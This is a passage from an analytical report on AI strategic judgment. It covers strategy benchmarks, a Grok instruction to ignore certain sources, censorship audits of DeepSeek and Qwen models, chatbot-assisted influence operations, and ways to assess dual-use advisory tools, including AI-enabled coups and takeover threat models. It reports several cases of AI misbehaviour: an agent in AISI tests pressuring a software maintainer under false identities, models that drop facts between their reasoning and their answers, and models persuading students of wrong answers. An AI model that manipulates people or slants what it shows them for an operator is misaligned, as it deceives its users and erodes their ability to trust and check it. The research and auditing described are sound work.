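A more recent test, CivBench, uses the computer game Civilization V, which also has several competing players. Gurkan and Lin (2026) ran 307 games with seven language models. A game can last hundreds of turns, so it is hard to tell from the final result which decisions were good. They trained a separate model to estimate each player's chance of winning throughout the game. If a player's chance falls from 40% to 25% after it declares war, the war was probably a mistake, even if the player wins in the end. This partly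 solves the problem of grading judgment by outcomes, provided the estimates are accurate.

### How far the results carry over

The tests cover different parts of strategic judgment.

| Test | Foreseeing | Choosing | Carrying out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kickstarter ranking | Yes, but nobody reacts to the forecast | No | No |
| Back Bay Battery | Partly, through sales forecasts | Yes | No |
| Payne's nuclear crises | Yes, with an opponent who reacts | Yes | Barely; an accident can change an order |
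| STAR | Only as part of playing well | Yes | Yes, in the real-time version |

A model may also already know a test. Back Bay Battery is a popular teaching exercise, and when Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win it, four gave detailed advice that matched public teaching materials. For the real test, they renamed the company "EnergyCo" and rewrote the background. When asked about the "EnergyCo" simulation by name, none of the six models could give useful advice. This is only weak evidence that the models wouldn't recognise the disguised test, because an invented name gives them almost nothing to recognise. Showing them the whole disguised briefing and asking whether it reminded them of anything would have been more convincing. Still, memory probably doesn't explain the newer models' decline, since remembering the solution should have helped them.

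In the crisis games, the models discussed escalation and credibility much as Cold War strategists did, and their training data almost certainly included a lot of Cold War strategy. They may have been applying it intelligently or just imitating it. Only a crisis that the old theories don't fit could show which they were doing.

All of these tests also provide a fixed set of moves. The battery manager fills in 14 numbers, and the nuclear leader picks from a list. The minister can do something nobody has listed, such as inviting the rival port to bid for the lease. Noticing such an option may be the hardest part of her job, and a test that lists the options can't measure it. The tests gave the models their information too, so an AI that chose well from a complete briefing might still choose badly from a slanted one.

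The simulated leaders don't have to convince a cabinet, and they have no generals who might refuse an order. Real institutions can stop a reckless plan or ruin a good one. In the battery game, a research budget takes effect as soon as the model submits it, but in a real company the engineers might leave or a manager might quietly spend the money on something else.

These gaps matter more for an AI that acts alone than for one that advises a minister, because the minister would carry out the plan. Good results in a simulation are therefore better evidence that an AI could help a capable person or government than that it could seize power by itself.

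### Using strategy tests to check for danger

None of these tests is a developer's dangerous-capability evaluation. Outside researchers designed the Kickstarter, battery, crisis and STAR tests and ran them on existing models. No developer had promised extra safeguards if a model did well. That fits the developers' safety frameworks, which set no threshold for strategic advice.

Turning one of these tests into such an evaluation would require changing the test as well as running it earlier. Most of them measure a model on its own, but the risk from an adviser depends on how much it helps the people it advises. Researchers would need to compare teams with and without the AI, preferably against human opponents who can surprise them. They would also need many more games than the 12 that each of Payne's models played against the others, because reliably showing that a team wins 60% of the time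 rather than 50% takes about 190.

Testers would also have to vary the instructions. GPT-5.2 looked passive until it faced a deadline, and o3-mini looked like the best manager until Allen and McDonald told it what to prioritise. A developer that tested either model in only one of those conditions could badly misjudge what it might do in the other.

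## What has been seen in deployed systems

Researchers can change a model's instructions to test their effect, but people using a deployed chatbot get whatever instructions its operator has written, usually without seeing them. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, saw some of its instructions and found one to leave out certain sources. This is a public example of the second of the three sources of harm in the port case, an operator who decides what the AI shows.

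### Grok's instruction to ignore sources

The line was "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the discovery to a user called Wyatt Walls, who posted screenshots on X. His post, reproduced by the news site Latin Times, places the line in the part of the prompt that returns search results. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reports that other users found traces of the line in the reasoning that Grok can display before it answers. When they asked who the biggest spreader of misinformation was, that reasoning mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Trump or Musk. TechCrunch reproduced this once, but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again.

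Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee who used to work at OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. Babuschkin said the system was "working as it should" and that he was glad xAI kept Grok's prompts open. But the prompt also included an instruction never to display it, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Babuschkin said this was only to stop Grok from including the prompt in its replies by accident.

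The evidence that the instruction existed is very good, because it comes from users, a news outlet that reproduced the behaviour, and xAI itself. The explanation of who added it and why comes from xAI alone. It's unclear how many answers the instruction changed or whether it changed any reader's mind.

Users found the instruction because they could read it. If xAI had instead trained Grok to avoid the same sources, users would have had no written instruction to find. They would have had to notice that certain articles never appeared, and then show that the search engine wasn't simply ranking them low. The port minister can't read her assistant's instructions, so she would face the same problem even if her supplier had only added one line to them.

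### What DeepSeek's model considers and what it tells the user

R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so auditors can look for material that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. In February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Mandarin, to comment on each one. For comparison, they also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

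| Result | 646 sensitive topics | 20 comparison topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An error message or a blank reply | 12 (1.9%) | 0 |
| Topic keywords in the reasoning but none in the answer | 72 (11.1%) | 0 |

The second row comes from a relevance score,

relevance = topic keywords in the answer ÷ topic keywords in the reasoning × 100

If the reasoning contains four keywords and the answer contains one of them, the score is 25. The 72 answers in the table scored zero. Answers to questions about particular events scored zero more often than answers about general issues, and zeros were most common on the legal system, politics and history. None of R1's answers about the environment or technology scored zero.

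A score of zero reflects a fairly crude omission, because a user who asks about a protest and gets an answer about something else will probably notice. An answer that repeats every keyword and drops only the most damaging fact would score 100. The score can also exaggerate omission, since an answer that uses synonyms for the keywords may score low but hide nothing. The comparison group has only 20 topics, so even if R1 dropped all the keywords 11% of the time on every subject, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing no such case in that group. But scores on sensitive topics were also significantly lower overall, so the difference is probably real.

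Qiu and colleagues then tried to reconstruct R1's unfiltered answers by giving its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's base model, and comparing V3's answers with R1's. Words such as "transparency", "data" and "government" were often missing from R1's answers. On general issues, R1 used "innovation", a favourite word of the official People's Daily, more often than V3 on 49 topics and less often on 17. The researchers see signs of suppression and propaganda in these differences. This comparison is weaker evidence than the keyword count, because the missing words also included "comment", "objective" and "suggestion", which V3 might have used only because it treated the reasoning as a text to review. V3 may also leave out some of the same things as R1, and the comparison would miss those.

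Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer cannot reveal a slant that is already in the reasoning. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English on a set of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, and its reasoning included the Chinese government's position. An auditor who compared that reasoning with the answer would have found nothing missing. The comparison is also impossible when a model gives no reasoning. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) found that smaller models derived from R1 skipped the reasoning without openly refusing to answer in more than 44% of their outputs on sensitive prompts.

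Comparing different models avoids both problems. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to R1 and a group of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed from the others in all ten categories, but a version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service, AWS, didn't diverge in the same way. DeepSeek may add something when it runs the model itself, or Amazon may have changed something; the comparison doesn't show which. A ministry therefore can't judge an assistant by the name of its underlying model.

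More recent DeepSeek models still treat these subjects differently. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving factually grounded criticism of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the harmless requests and 83% of those involving criticism of China. These figures mostly measure whether a model will handle a claim at all, so they don't show what it leaves out when it does answer.

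To count omissions directly, an auditor needs a list of facts the answer could have included. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) built such a list in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They had GPT-4.1-mini, which answers freely on these subjects, respond 20 times to each of 90 questions. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared at least three times and that another model had confirmed. They checked whether answers from Qwen3, a family of models from another Chinese developer, mentioned each fact, contradicted it or left it out.

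Qwen3 sometimes gave the correct facts and sometimes denied them, so a lack of knowledge can't explain all its omissions and errors. When the researchers asked the models to judge their own answers, they were also good at picking out the false ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which Qwen3 did badly, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it misleads ordinary users. Their list would also miss anything that GPT-4.1-mini tends to leave out. An auditor could still do something similar for the port file by having several independent systems list the facts that matter to the lease and counting how many reach the minister.

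### Influence operations that used chatbots

The owners of Grok and DeepSeek control what their systems show. Propagandists who use someone else's chatbot have to find their own audience, and companies that ban them try to estimate its size. OpenAI uses a six-point "Breakout Scale", which rates how far an operation spread beyond the accounts that started it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably came from China, including one OpenAI calls "Tech and Tariffs". OpenAI describes an older operation, "Nine-emdash Line", as similar to others from China.

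| Operation | Reach that OpenAI found | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tech and Tariffs | Posts on one platform, with no sign of spreading | 1 |
| Nine-emdash Line | Comments on several platforms, often answered only by the network's own accounts | 2 |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran), social media | Little engagement | 2 |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran), articles | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
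| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Public comments by politicians in several countries | 5 |

Dark Clark is the only operation OpenAI has rated as high as 5. In one part, the operators claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news outlet covered one event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

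AI did little of this work. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a small part of the job. So the case is good evidence that a deceptive campaign can get a politician's attention, but much weaker evidence that a persuasive model made the difference. The operators' own reports aren't reliable evidence of how well they did. They asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, and OpenAI couldn't confirm everything they claimed.

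The same operation ran a fake think tank, whose local employees interviewed real experts and wrote reports in good faith. This is closer to selecting what people see than the forged letters were. Whoever commissions research can slant a set of reports by choosing the questions and the experts, even if the employees write nothing false. OpenAI could identify the think tank as part of an influence operation because its owners had lied about who they were.

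The Iranian operation suggests that getting past an editor matters more than posting a lot. It used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to real publications under the names of seven invented journalists. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reports OpenAI's finding that, among the 30 operations it has studied since early 2024, those that placed material in established outlets generally reached more people than those confined to social media.

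Anthropic's newest report, from September 2026, covers an influence campaign in Malaysia. According to The Standard's *Malaysia wants Anthropic to explain AI use in influence campaign*, a group probably based in Turkey used Claude to build a system for targeting voters by constituency, about 1,000 fake accounts on X, and a fake news site, and sold this as a service. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had reached genuine communities before it was stopped. Google published a threat report in November 2026, but ETV Bharat's Odia-language account (2026) covers only its findings on cyberattacks and gives no figures for the reach of influence operations.

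### What low reach means

Most of these campaigns reached few people, and the simplest explanation is that they were bad. An operation called Stop News had an X account with 172 followers. Its YouTube channel recorded about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that news organisations had cited them. View counts also don't measure whether viewers believed what they saw.

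Cyabra, a social media monitoring company, studied about 274,000 posts on six races in the 2026 US midterm elections. It classified roughly one post in nine as inauthentic, but real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. Cyabra didn't establish who ran the inauthentic accounts or whether they changed any votes, and people rather than AI ran some of them.

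Weak detection could produce the same picture. Suppose that 80 of 100 operations are clumsy and 20 are skilful, and that a company catches half of the clumsy ones but only a tenth of the skilful ones. It will report on 40 clumsy operations and 2 skilful ones. Its readers will conclude that about 5% of operations are skilful, when the true figure is 20%.

The companies' own cases suggest that they miss a lot. In February 2026, OpenAI described a single ChatGPT account whose user had uploaded reports about a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. CyberScoop reported that most of that work took place outside ChatGPT, partly with Chinese AI models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that operators may use different models at different stages. Dark Clark had the widest reach of any operation OpenAI has exposed, and its paperwork helped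 reveal it. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the operators had used AI as a shortcut and "it helped get them caught".

OpenAI and Anthropic have since assigned more staff to the problem. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that both companies set up election "war rooms" before the midterms, and that OpenAI's staff examined prompts its software had flagged as attempts to create false text or images about the election. These efforts may catch more forgeries, but probably not one-sided selections of true articles.

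Reach is also the wrong measure for some kinds of influence. A slanted briefing for the port minister has only one reader, so it would rate very low on a scale of public spread even if it determined the decision on the lease.

### Agents, daily briefings and advertising

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an AI agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused to comply. The incident is evidence that a system may attempt this kind of manipulation, but one failed attempt doesn't show how often deployed agents try it or how often they succeed.

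Ordinary commercial products raise the question of selection more directly, because their purpose is to choose what to show. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025, it said the service would do research overnight and give each user a short set of updates in the morning, drawing on past chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. That description doesn't cover which items were nearly included, or how much the service favours things users will enjoy over things they need to know.

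OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence those answers. Users can check the first two promises by looking at the screen, but checking the third requires an experiment like the one with the supplier's commission, with an advertiser as the party who stands to gain. Randomised studies of sponsored advice can show whether such influence is possible, but finding out whether OpenAI has kept its promise requires testing ChatGPT itself.

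### Which cases come to light

Every influence operation in these reports used something false that could be detected, such as an invented journalist or a fake account. Grok's instruction contained nothing false, but it named two of the world's most famous people. An instruction to "prefer official sources" might have removed many of the same articles, and users who read it might well have approved.

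The audits of Chinese models had a different advantage, because the researchers knew which topics to test. China Digital Times had already collected hundreds of censored topics, and events such as the Tiananmen Square killings are well documented elsewhere. Nobody keeps a list of subjects that a port company would like an AI to avoid. An auditor who didn't already suspect a slant towards the lease would have little reason to ask about the company's legal disputes at other ports.

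Publicity can also make the problem look larger than it is. Operators exaggerate their results to please their employers, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that some of their internal reports used misleading calculations. Companies that sell monitoring have an incentive to find problems, and journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot that protects Elon Musk than one that leaves out a minor detail.

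The lack of known cases, though, is weak evidence that no deployed system is skillfully slanting what it shows people. If there were ten hidden slants, each with a 5% chance of coming to light in a given year, there would be about a 60% chance that the public heard of none that year. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for AI risks in general, in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

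## How to assess an AI tool for better judgment that could also be misused

The port minister might want an AI tool that forecasts strikes and predicts how the company and the rival port would respond to each possible lease. The port company could use the same tool to work out how to get her to sign the terms the company prefers. Whoever builds, funds or releases such a tool has to weigh both uses, probably before anyone knows how often people will misuse it.

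### The case for building such tools

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three tools for what it calls strategic awareness.

"Ambient superforecasting" would make a good forecast as easy to get as a search result. The tool would turn a vague question into several precise ones, look up how often similar things have happened, search for other relevant information and return probabilities. "Scenario planning on tap" would simulate the decisions of everyone involved, while a "game master" system determined the results. After hundreds of runs, it would report which outcomes were common and which small changes altered them. "Automated OSINT" (open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information) would let a reader click on a company's statement and see the likely motives behind it. The minister could get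 the odds of a strike, compare simulations of a ten-year and a thirty-year lease, and check what the company gains by promising jobs.

Forethought expects benefits beyond better individual decisions. If many people have similar analyses, it becomes harder for anyone to profit from knowing more than others. People might also notice slow changes they would otherwise miss, such as a gradual loss of human influence to AI systems.

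Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) for improving only some of the AI abilities that affect people's beliefs. He wants AI to be good at persuading people of true things relative to its ability to persuade them of anything, and good at understanding the world relative to its ability to build new technologies. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who don't want one but underestimate the danger. He says his estimate of the probability of a takeover would more than halve if people had reasonable beliefs about that danger.

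Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for decision analysis, argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025) that existing technology is enough to make AI systems that do the work of strategists, policy analysts and public intellectuals. The most trusted human intellectuals rely mostly on public information and careful analysis, and he thinks software can do the same. He distinguishes an AI twice as effective as the best human intellectuals from one a hundred times as effective. He thinks taking advice from the weaker AI could be safer than taking it from people, and he would use that AI to help decide whether and how to build anything stronger.

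One reason Gooen gives for worrying less is that good strategy matters less than strategists think. He suggests that a company that improved its overall strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%, because most of its success depends on execution or on advantages such as a monopoly. Leaders also often make bad decisions because of conflicts of interest or stubbornness, while somebody they ignore is already recommending the right move. But if better strategic advice has such modest effects, it will do only modest good too. The benefits and dangers both grow with the power of the advice, so an advocate has to assume the same power when estimating each.

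### Strategy as the last missing ability

A commenter on Gooen's essay worried that strategic skill could be the last thing an AI needs to become able to take over the world, so making AI more strategic might make a takeover happen sooner. The commenter preferred more passive systems that check and organise knowledge, as universities do now.

Gooen replied that he would share this worry only if he believed that strategic thinking was the main obstacle to more powerful AI, that people's choices affected when AI overcame it, and that a very large jump in ability would follow soon afterwards. He finds this picture "too clean". He expects AI to get better at different parts of strategy over a long period, with limited effects each time. For example, a firm with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective a year.

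In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman also doubt that strategic brilliance is decisive. One argument for this view is that if more information-processing ability kept making people better leaders, exceptionally intelligent people should have a distinct advantage as chief executives, and they don't seem to. This is suggestive, but the range of human ability is narrow compared with what an AI might reach, and many chief executives already have clever people working for them.

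In strategy tests, models that forecast well sometimes managed badly, which supports Gooen's view that strategy isn't a single ability. But these results don't fully answer the commenter's point, because a system that can hack, persuade and forecast may still be fairly harmless if it can't hold to a plan for several years. In that case, the ability it lacks is the one a developer of judgment tools would want to improve. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* treats projects to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents as the most worrying, because those jobs need all these abilities at once.

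Gooen suggests keeping the systems as tools with little power to act and making them slow and expensive to run. Those limits help against an AI that acts on its own, but much less against a person who carries out an AI's advice.

### Exclusive advice and the seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. A would-be autocrat normally needs planners, analysts and officers, any of whom might refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI adviser that only he can use would replace some of them, and his opponents would have no comparable adviser.

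*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. The post argues that a smaller coalition could cause disruption at a critical moment because Mythos lets people attack digital infrastructure faster and with less expertise. Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, privileged access so that they could strengthen their defences. Using a head start this way seems sensible, but it also concentrates a dangerous ability in a few organisations, which makes coups easier, and everyone else has to trust whoever picks the partners.

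The usual reply is to spread access. Finnveden thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so they can check one another. This works against a coup that depends on secrecy or surprise, but less well if the plotters also have an army, since an opposition party that forecasts the coup accurately may still be unable to stop it.

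Warning leaders about AI-enabled coups could make the danger worse. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* described a cynical world in which leaders respond to the threat by installing their allies to supervise AI companies and racing harder against China. The commenter raised this as a possibility to consider and didn't endorse it. Still, a leader who fears that a rival will seize power has a reason to seek more power first, so the proposed remedy has to reassure each side that the other can't get ahead.

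### Whether truth has an advantage

Many of these arguments depend on whether AI makes true beliefs easier to spread than false ones. If it does, giving everyone a more persuasive adviser should make people's beliefs more accurate on average, even though liars would have one too. Otherwise, releasing the adviser mostly helps whoever works hardest at persuading.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives theoretical reasons why persuading people of the truth could be easier or harder than persuading them of falsehoods. A true account is consistent with itself, while someone defending a falsehood may have to hide or explain away contradictions. But an honest persuader has to stick to the facts, while a liar can pick whatever premise suits the audience. Finnveden cited an early test in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things.

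The newest experiments are less encouraging. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and had GPT-4.5 discuss five of them with each student. They told the AI to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to make things up. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last conversation was always about a question the student had been unsure about, and the AI always argued against the student's answer. It succeeded 76% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 82% when arguing for the wrong one.

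That difference could easily be due to chance. With about 60 students on each side, the results are compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for truth to a 20-point advantage for falsehood. The choice of questions may also have put truth at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked ones that people tend to get wrong, presumably often because the wrong answer feels natural. In the first conversation, on questions students felt sure about, the AI succeeded 81% of the time with right answers and 61% with wrong ones. That gap wasn't statistically significant either, but it fits the pattern across all four experiments, in which truth had an advantage only among people who were already very confident.

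Feedback mattered more. Students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation. By the last conversation, an AI that had been right all four times persuaded 95% of them, and one that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61%. When Jones and colleagues gave no feedback, the AI's record didn't help people. They followed an always-wrong adviser 48% of the time and an always-right one 38% of the time.

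Students who got feedback could tell that the bad adviser was often wrong, but not why. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the chance that it was making honest mistakes at 5.7 and the chance that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compared AI that argued for conspiracy theories with AI that argued against them. It found no difference in the average change in belief, even though there is so much evidence against most conspiracy theories. Debunking did better on two other measures. It produced more of the very large changes in belief, and it shifted what people were willing to post on social media about three times as much as promotion did, counting only conversations in which the model had agreed to promote the theory. People who had been talked into a theory could also be talked out of it.

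People seem more reluctant to spread a conspiracy theory than to believe it, so a public argument between honest and dishonest chatbots might still favour the truth. That reluctance doesn't help with the port lease, because the minister can sign it based on a private belief.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared AI with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the human persuaders at steering participants towards both correct and wrong answers. DeepSeek v3 reliably outperformed them only at steering participants towards wrong answers. These results suggest that replacing human persuaders with AI may help deceivers at least as much as it helps honest people, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

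The experiments suggest that people are more likely to favor the truth when they already know something about the subject or soon find out who was right. The debate experiments showed that an opposing adviser also helps. A tool that forecasts next month's strikes could give users prompt feedback. Advice on thirty-year leases can't be tested that soon, so the designers of a tool that provides it would have to rely on opposing advisers and checkable sources.

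Training may also favor persuasiveness over accuracy. Finnveden points out that it's easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true, and developers can most easily train what they can measure.

An AI that informs a minister could mislead them by choosing which true documents to show, even if truth had a large advantage over falsehood. An assessment of a judgment tool therefore has to examine what the tool selects as well as whether its statements are true.

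### Who gets access

The assessor should begin with access, because the same tool can be much more dangerous when only one person or group has it than when many do. The assessor needs to know who can buy the tool, who gets the strongest version, how long everyone else has to wait for it, and whether an opposition party or a journalist can run the same version as the government.

Price can make access unequal even if the tool is open to all. Forethought warns that if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing power, the richest users could use their better forecasts to outmanoeuvre everyone else, and then have more to spend on the next forecast. Suppose a £10 query gives the dockers' union a decent forecast of the company's next move, and a £100,000 query gives the company an excellent forecast of the union's. The tool has then widened the gap between them. The assessor should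 measure how much performance rises with spending. If performance levels off at £50, wide release is a fairly good safeguard.

Wide release also gives the tool to people who would misuse it. Forethought lists private scheming among its worries, and its "best guess" is that the tools would do more good than harm. Giving a hundred organisations of different kinds access to the same version on the same date might be a reasonable compromise while the later questions are still open.

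### Uplift on harmless stand-in tasks

Nobody can ethically test whether a tool helps people stage a coup, but evaluators can use a stand-in task that requires the same skills and is harmless whether it succeeds or fails. For example, teams could try to take control of the board of a fictional housing cooperative. They would have to predict how other members would vote, recruit allies, hide their intentions and respond when somebody noticed. Other volunteers would play the members and try to prevent the takeover.

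Half of the attacking teams would get the new tool, and the other half would get a search engine and the current public chatbots. The difference in success between the two groups would be the uplift. Graders should count seats won rather than score the written plans, because an AI can make a poor plan read well.

If 30% of teams succeed with existing tools and 45% with the new one, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The researchers would need about 160 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, so a trial with a dozen teams would reveal very little.

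A stand-in also leaves out parts of the real situation. Volunteers in a game don't fear prison, and the people they recruit have no careers to lose. A large uplift in the game is a good reason for caution, but a small uplift is weaker evidence that the tool is safe, because the tool might help most with the parts the game left out, such as judging which generals would stay loyal.

### Whether defenders gain as much

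The cooperative game can also test defence, if the researchers vary who has the tool on each side. The success rates below are invented.

| Attackers' success rate | Defenders with existing tools | Defenders with the new tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers with existing tools | 30% | 20% |
| Attackers with the new tool | 45% | 32% |

In this example, attackers gain 15 points if only they have the tool, but 2 points if both sides have it. Releasing it to both sides at once would do little harm in the game. Giving it to attackers a year earlier would do a lot of harm, and giving it to defenders first would make everyone safer while the head start lasted. A developer who tested only the attackers would see the 15-point rise and might cancel a tool that was nearly neutral in general use.

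A trial of practical size could rule out a large advantage for attackers, but it couldn't confirm that the tool was neutral. Distinguishing 32% from 30% would take about 8,400 teams in each group.

Some tools probably favour defence by their nature. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* gives the example of software that traces where a claim came from, since a whole history of sources is hard to fake. Politicians might respond with subtler language, but readers would still be better off. Automated OSINT is harder to classify. Forethought notes that people with private information would have a big advantage when using it, and that it would encourage everyone to reveal facts more selectively. If the port company can combine the tool with its own confidential accounts, it may learn more about the minister than she learns about the company.

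### How fast the harm would arrive

An assessor should compare how long a misuse takes to do damage with how long others need to notice and respond. If a company uses the tool's forecasts to win slightly better terms from ports each year, the ports have time to compare contracts and buy the tool themselves. But if a faction uses the tool to time a weekend takeover of a ministry, a monthly review of misuse will come too late. Google justifies moderate security on the grounds that manipulation does harm slowly, and this reasoning doesn't apply to every use of strategic advice.

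Forethought argues that societies have usually adapted to new ways of deceiving people, but at human speed, and AI may change conditions much faster. If a defence takes ten years to develop, as one did for newspapers, it may not be ready in time.

A gradual release helps with some of this. If a hundred organisations use the tool for three months, developers should see frauds and failed bargains that take weeks to emerge, but they won't see harms that take years, such as officials forgetting how to judge a forecast for themselves. Speed matters less if people can undo the damage, but the minister can't undo the lease once she has signed it.

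### Combining the answers into an estimate of risk

The answers so far feed into a simple product:

risk = frequency of attempts × probability of harm per attempt × size of harm

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) uses a similar formula for the danger that AI persuades people to give up control of it. That formula counts the decisions an AI could sway, while the version here counts attempts.

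Access mostly affects how often people attempt harm. Uplift and defence affect the probability that an attempt succeeds, and speed affects the size of the harm, because harm that people notice late has longer to grow. Suppose that 20 people a year try a certain kind of fraud, 2% succeed, and each success costs £5 million. The expected loss is £2 million a year. If a tool raises the success rate to 3%, the loss becomes £3 million. If it also makes fraud look easy enough that 30 people try, the loss is £4.5 million. An uplift study measures the change in the success rate but not the increase in attempts.

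The calculation is much less certain for very large harms. Suppose someone attempts to seize power once every ten years, a success would do £1 trillion of damage, and the tool raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The expected loss rises by £10 million a year, four times the loss from the extra fraud, but no experiment with volunteers could tell those two probabilities apart. Levy and colleagues surveyed eight experts for FAR.AI, a research organisation, and found that the experts disagreed widely on which scenarios were riskiest.

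The formula is still useful because people can use it to identify which number they disagree about. Someone who thinks attempts at misuse are rare and someone who thinks they nearly always fail might both call the tool safe, but only the first would change her mind if the developer found hundreds of suspicious requests in its records. The assessor should also run the calculation for harms the tool prevents. If better forecasts prevent one disastrous £50 million contract every five years, they save an average of £10 million a year.

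### Who controls selection

Even when users are honest, a tool's owner could exploit them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes an actor who builds a tool that looks neutral but serves a private agenda. It presents another route as more likely, in which a mediocre tool wins people's trust early and keeps it because its maker has a commercial interest in having it praise itself and disparage its rivals. This could happen without anyone planning to deceive users, for example if a company used its profits as a training signal without considering how that affects the tool's advice.

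The owner of a strategic tool can slant it in more ways than the owner of a reading assistant can. The owner can influence which scenarios it simulates, which past events it treats as similar, and how the "game master" models dockers' behavior. Forethought warns that a systematic bias in those judgments would distort everything that depends on them. If the simulated dockers always give in after a week, the minister will see three hundred scenarios in which the lease goes well.

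The assessor should find out who can change the instructions, whether users can read them, and whether outsiders can test the version users get. Forethought would like organisations that serve the public to build these tools, but expects few can afford to. As a cheaper compromise, it suggests that they publish evaluations of other people's tools.

### A selection audit with 200 documents

Suppose an auditor assembles a file of 200 documents about an invented port lease. Before anyone runs the tool, three people who don't know what its operator wants agree on the ten most important documents in favour of the lease and the ten most important against it. The other 180 are routine. The tool then writes a briefing that includes eight of the ten favourable documents and three of the ten unfavourable ones.

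The gap is 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.38

so the gap is 50 points, plus or minus 38. The tool's real tendency could be anything from a mild slant of 12 points to an extreme one of 88. Even that is a little too confident, because the formula is rough for such small numbers. If a fair tool picked 11 of the 20 important documents at random, it would produce a split at least this uneven, in one direction or the other, about 7% of the time.

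With 100 important documents on each side and the same rates, the margin shrinks to about 12 points, which leaves little doubt about the slant. The auditor could reach that number of documents with ten files of this kind. Running the tool a hundred times on the original file wouldn't be a substitute, because it would only measure precisely how the tool treats those twenty documents.

The audit compares shares rather than totals, so it doesn't require false balance. If a file held 70 important documents in favour and 30 against, a briefing with seven in favour and three against would have no gap.

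A gap alone doesn't show that the tool is following the operator's preference. The favourable documents might be shorter or clearer, or the tool might be bad at recognising legal risks. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with the preference reversed, replacing "promote foreign investment" with "keep ports in domestic hands" and changing nothing else. Half the difference between the two gaps is the part that depends on the preference, and half their sum is the part that stays the same when the preference is reversed.

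| Gap with the original preference | Gap with it reversed | Follows the preference | Stays put |
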